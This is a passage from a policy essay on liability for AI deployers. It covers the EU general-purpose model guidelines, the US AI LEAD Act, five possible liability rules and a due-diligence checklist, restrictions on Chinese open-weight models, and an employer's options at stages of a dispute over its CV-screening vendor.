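The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models set a different rule for models whose developers have clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU. If a vendor nonetheless builds such a model into a system and sells the system there, the vendor counts as the model's provider. It then has to publish the training-data summary and keep technical documentation, though it may not have access to the records it needs. In practice, this gives vendors a reason to respect the exclusion. The guidelines don't bind courts, and they don't make an employer a provider merely for using the vendor's product.

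In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems. It is aimed mainly at developers, but a deployer could be held liable in the developer's place if it substantially modified or misused the system, or if the victim could not get compensation from the developer. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States on whom claimants could serve legal papers. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

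These schemes share the sensible principle that a company that brings a product to market should answer for an absent maker before an ordinary user does. An importer or vendor can spread the cost over many customers and refuse to deal with a developer that has no assets, but a deployer that bought one copy can do neither. The AI LEAD Act goes further by exposing to liability some deployers that have not changed the product. These deployers might not learn that their supplier is insolvent until a victim sues them.

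### Five possible rules for deployers

Legislators could deal with a developer's wrongdoing in at least five ways. The table leaves out the deployer's own wrongs, such as discriminating against applicants, for which the deployer would remain liable in every case.

| Rule | Who pays | Who checks | Effect on small deployers | Easiest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | The developer, or the victim if the developer cannot pay | Regulators and the developer | None | Buying from cheap suppliers with no assets |
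| Liability on actual knowledge | Deployers that carry on after learning of the wrong | Few deployers | Small | Never asking |
| Constructive knowledge with a safe harbour | Deployers that skipped the set checks | Every deployer, up to a fixed level | Moderate, if the checks are short | Filling in forms and ignoring the answers |
| Strict liability with a claim against the developer | The deployer first, then the developer if it is solvent | Deployers with much to lose, and their insurers | Severe, because they must pay before recovering anything | Using the system through a company with few assets |
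| Ban on use after a ruling | Deployers bear the cost of switching | Courts and regulators | Low until a sudden ban | Settling before judgment, or renaming the model |

Exempting deployers from liability works reasonably well for copyright while developers can pay, as Anthropic did when authors sued it. It works worst when the developer has no money or assets that claimants can reach, because its customers still benefit from the wrong while its victims get no compensation.

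If liability requires actual knowledge, organisations have an incentive to stay ignorant. Legislators could reduce that incentive by treating a formal notice from the victim as knowledge. But a developer could then send notices to a competitor's customers to frighten them away, as the court in *Silvaco* feared. To discourage this, the law could require a notice to contain solid evidence, such as a judgment or an admission by the accused developer, and penalise anyone who knowingly sends a false notice.

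A safe harbour tells deployers in advance which checks are enough. British bribery law has something similar. A company is liable when someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it can prove that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. For AI, a short list could work for most deployers:

- get the name and version of the model, with a promise of notice before it changes
- read the published training-data summary, and search for court and regulator findings against the developer
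- ask the supplier in writing whether anyone used pirated, leaked or stolen data, and keep the reply
- test the system on the deployer's own work before relying on it and after every important change
- name someone who can switch the system off, and plan how to carry on without it.

The first three checks cover whether the system was built unlawfully, and the last two cover whether it behaves unlawfully. An employer could complete all but the testing in a few days. Large deployers and those using AI for dangerous work should do more, such as paying for a shared audit. A deployer in Europe would need to do some of this anyway for the "appropriate assessment" that data protection authorities expect.

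The main danger is that deployers will do the listed checks and nothing more. The safe harbour should therefore protect only deployers that acted on what they found, and should never excuse actual knowledge. A deployer that completed every check but knew its vendor was using a stolen model should not be protected. A regulator would also have to keep the list up to date. A list written in 2023 would not have included the EU training-data summary, which did not yet exist.

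Strict liability helps victims most at first, because they don't have to prove what the deployer knew. In the October debate, the Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, where the manufacturer must pay for the damage. The comparison supports strict liability for developers better than for deployers, since nobody expects a person to compensate the neighbours merely because they bought the charger.

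The deployer's claim against the developer may also be worth very little. If a small firm pays a victim £100,000 but its contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees of £3,000, the firm recovers 3% of what it paid. Legislators would have to override such caps, or the loss would stay with whoever the victim sued. The European Union's Product Liability Directive allows contracts to shift losses in one case, where a manufacturer gives up its right to recover from a small company that supplied defective software. That protects small developers, but a similar exception for AI deployers would leave a small customer bearing a developer's losses.

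Victims may also struggle to trace who caused the harm. Blycha and colleagues point out that agents from different organisations may work together, and argue that existing legal processes are badly suited to deciding who should be liable for them. Even a no-fault rule can't help a victim who doesn't know whose agent did the damage.

A ban after a ruling is the easiest rule to follow, because deployers can use a model until an authority tells them to stop. If a trial court's decision were enough to trigger the ban, customers might spend a lot complying before an appeal court reversed the decision. If only final decisions counted, the ban could come after everyone had moved to a newer model. Developers could also avoid a ban by settling, as Anthropic did with the authors who sued it. Any ban should give deployers time to find a replacement, except where continued use would endanger people.

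### Restrictions on Chinese models

Some American legislators want to restrict models because of who made them, without waiting for a ruling on each one. In November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, setting a standard for where models come from, and creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in a product.

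The chairs object to both how Chinese models are built and how they behave. They accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. They also warn that the models can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss, and that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese model for a few thousand dollars. But a restriction by country also covers developers that did nothing unlawful, so it is better understood as a security measure than as a form of liability.

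One restriction is already in force. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The No Adversarial AI Act, which Congress has not passed, would extend the ban to all models from countries the United States treats as foreign adversaries.

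The House Homeland Security Committee defends early action by pointing to the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about their equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. AI models would be harder to trace than radio equipment, and the Homeland Security Committee admits that much of their use is hard to track. The bill of materials may therefore do more good than the ban, because contractors can't obey the ban if they don't know what is inside their software.

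The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, has asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because many industries benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The alliance speaks for an industry that wants cheap models, but limiting access would also raise costs for small deployers. A start-up with a federal contract, for example, might have to replace a free model with one that charges for every request. The chairs' proposal to limit the ban to government work and critical infrastructure would at least exempt small businesses such as a bakery that uses a Chinese model to count its stock.

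### The employer at four moments

Suppose the employer receives 4,000 applications a year. Before buying the CV-screening system, it makes the checks listed above and tests how the system ranks past applications. It asks the vendor for an indemnity that covers training data, proof of insurance, and a right to end the contract if a court or regulator rules against the model's developer. The vendor may not agree to all of this. But if it won't even name the model, and the vendor of a comparable product will name theirs, the employer should buy the comparable product.

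The employer also asks how fast the vendor could change models. Anthropic can end its contract with a customer on 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service. A vendor that needs three months to adapt to another model could leave its customers without a system for two months. The employer can protect itself by keeping enough trained recruiters to read CVs by hand for a while.

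When the newspaper story appears eight months later, the employer should write to the vendor within a few days to ask whether the story concerns the version it uses, what the developer says about it, and whether the indemnity still applies. It should also make a note to tell its insurer. It can give the vendor 30 days to reply and keep using the system in the meantime. If the vendor doesn't reply, or admits the copying and plans to do nothing about it, the employer should start looking for another product. If the story had instead alleged that the system marks down women, the employer should repeat its own tests at once and stop using the rankings if the tests confirm the problem.

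After a court finding, the employer needs to know which model the ruling covers, whether an appeal is pending, and whether the order restricts customers or only the developer. If the court found that the developer pirated books, the employer can usually keep using the system while it arranges a replacement, unless the order or another law forbids it. But it should not extend its contract or pay in advance for the developer's next model. If the court found that the system the employer uses discriminates, the employer should stop relying on its rankings the same day.

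Replacing the system and repeating the discrimination tests could take one or two months if the vendor can run another model in the same software. Finding a new vendor might take three to six months, because the employer must compare products, negotiate a contract, assess the effect on applicants' data and train its staff. These are rough estimates, but the House Homeland Security Committee also expects replacing a model to take months in some cases. Over three months the employer would receive about 1,000 applications, and reading them by hand at five minutes each would take 83 hours, which a recruitment team can manage. A hospital that had organised its appointments around an AI system might not be able to stop using it so quickly, so it should prepare a backup in advance.

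If the model's developer becomes insolvent, its servers may go offline with little warning, and the vendor will have to switch models. Any indemnity from the developer becomes an unsecured debt, and unsecured creditors often recover only a small part of what they are owed. If the vendor itself fails, the employer loses the software too. The employer should download its records while it still can, since it will need the old scores to defend itself against claims from rejected applicants. In Britain, it may be able to claim directly from the vendor's liability insurer under a 2010 law on insolvent policyholders, if the policy covers the loss.

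Copyright owners who can no longer recover from the developer may demand payment from its former customers. The employer should take legal advice before it pays, because the developer's insolvency does not make an ordinary customer liable as an accessory. Applicants who suffered discrimination have a stronger claim, because the employer owes them compensation for its own wrong. The employer may now be unable to recover that money from anyone else.
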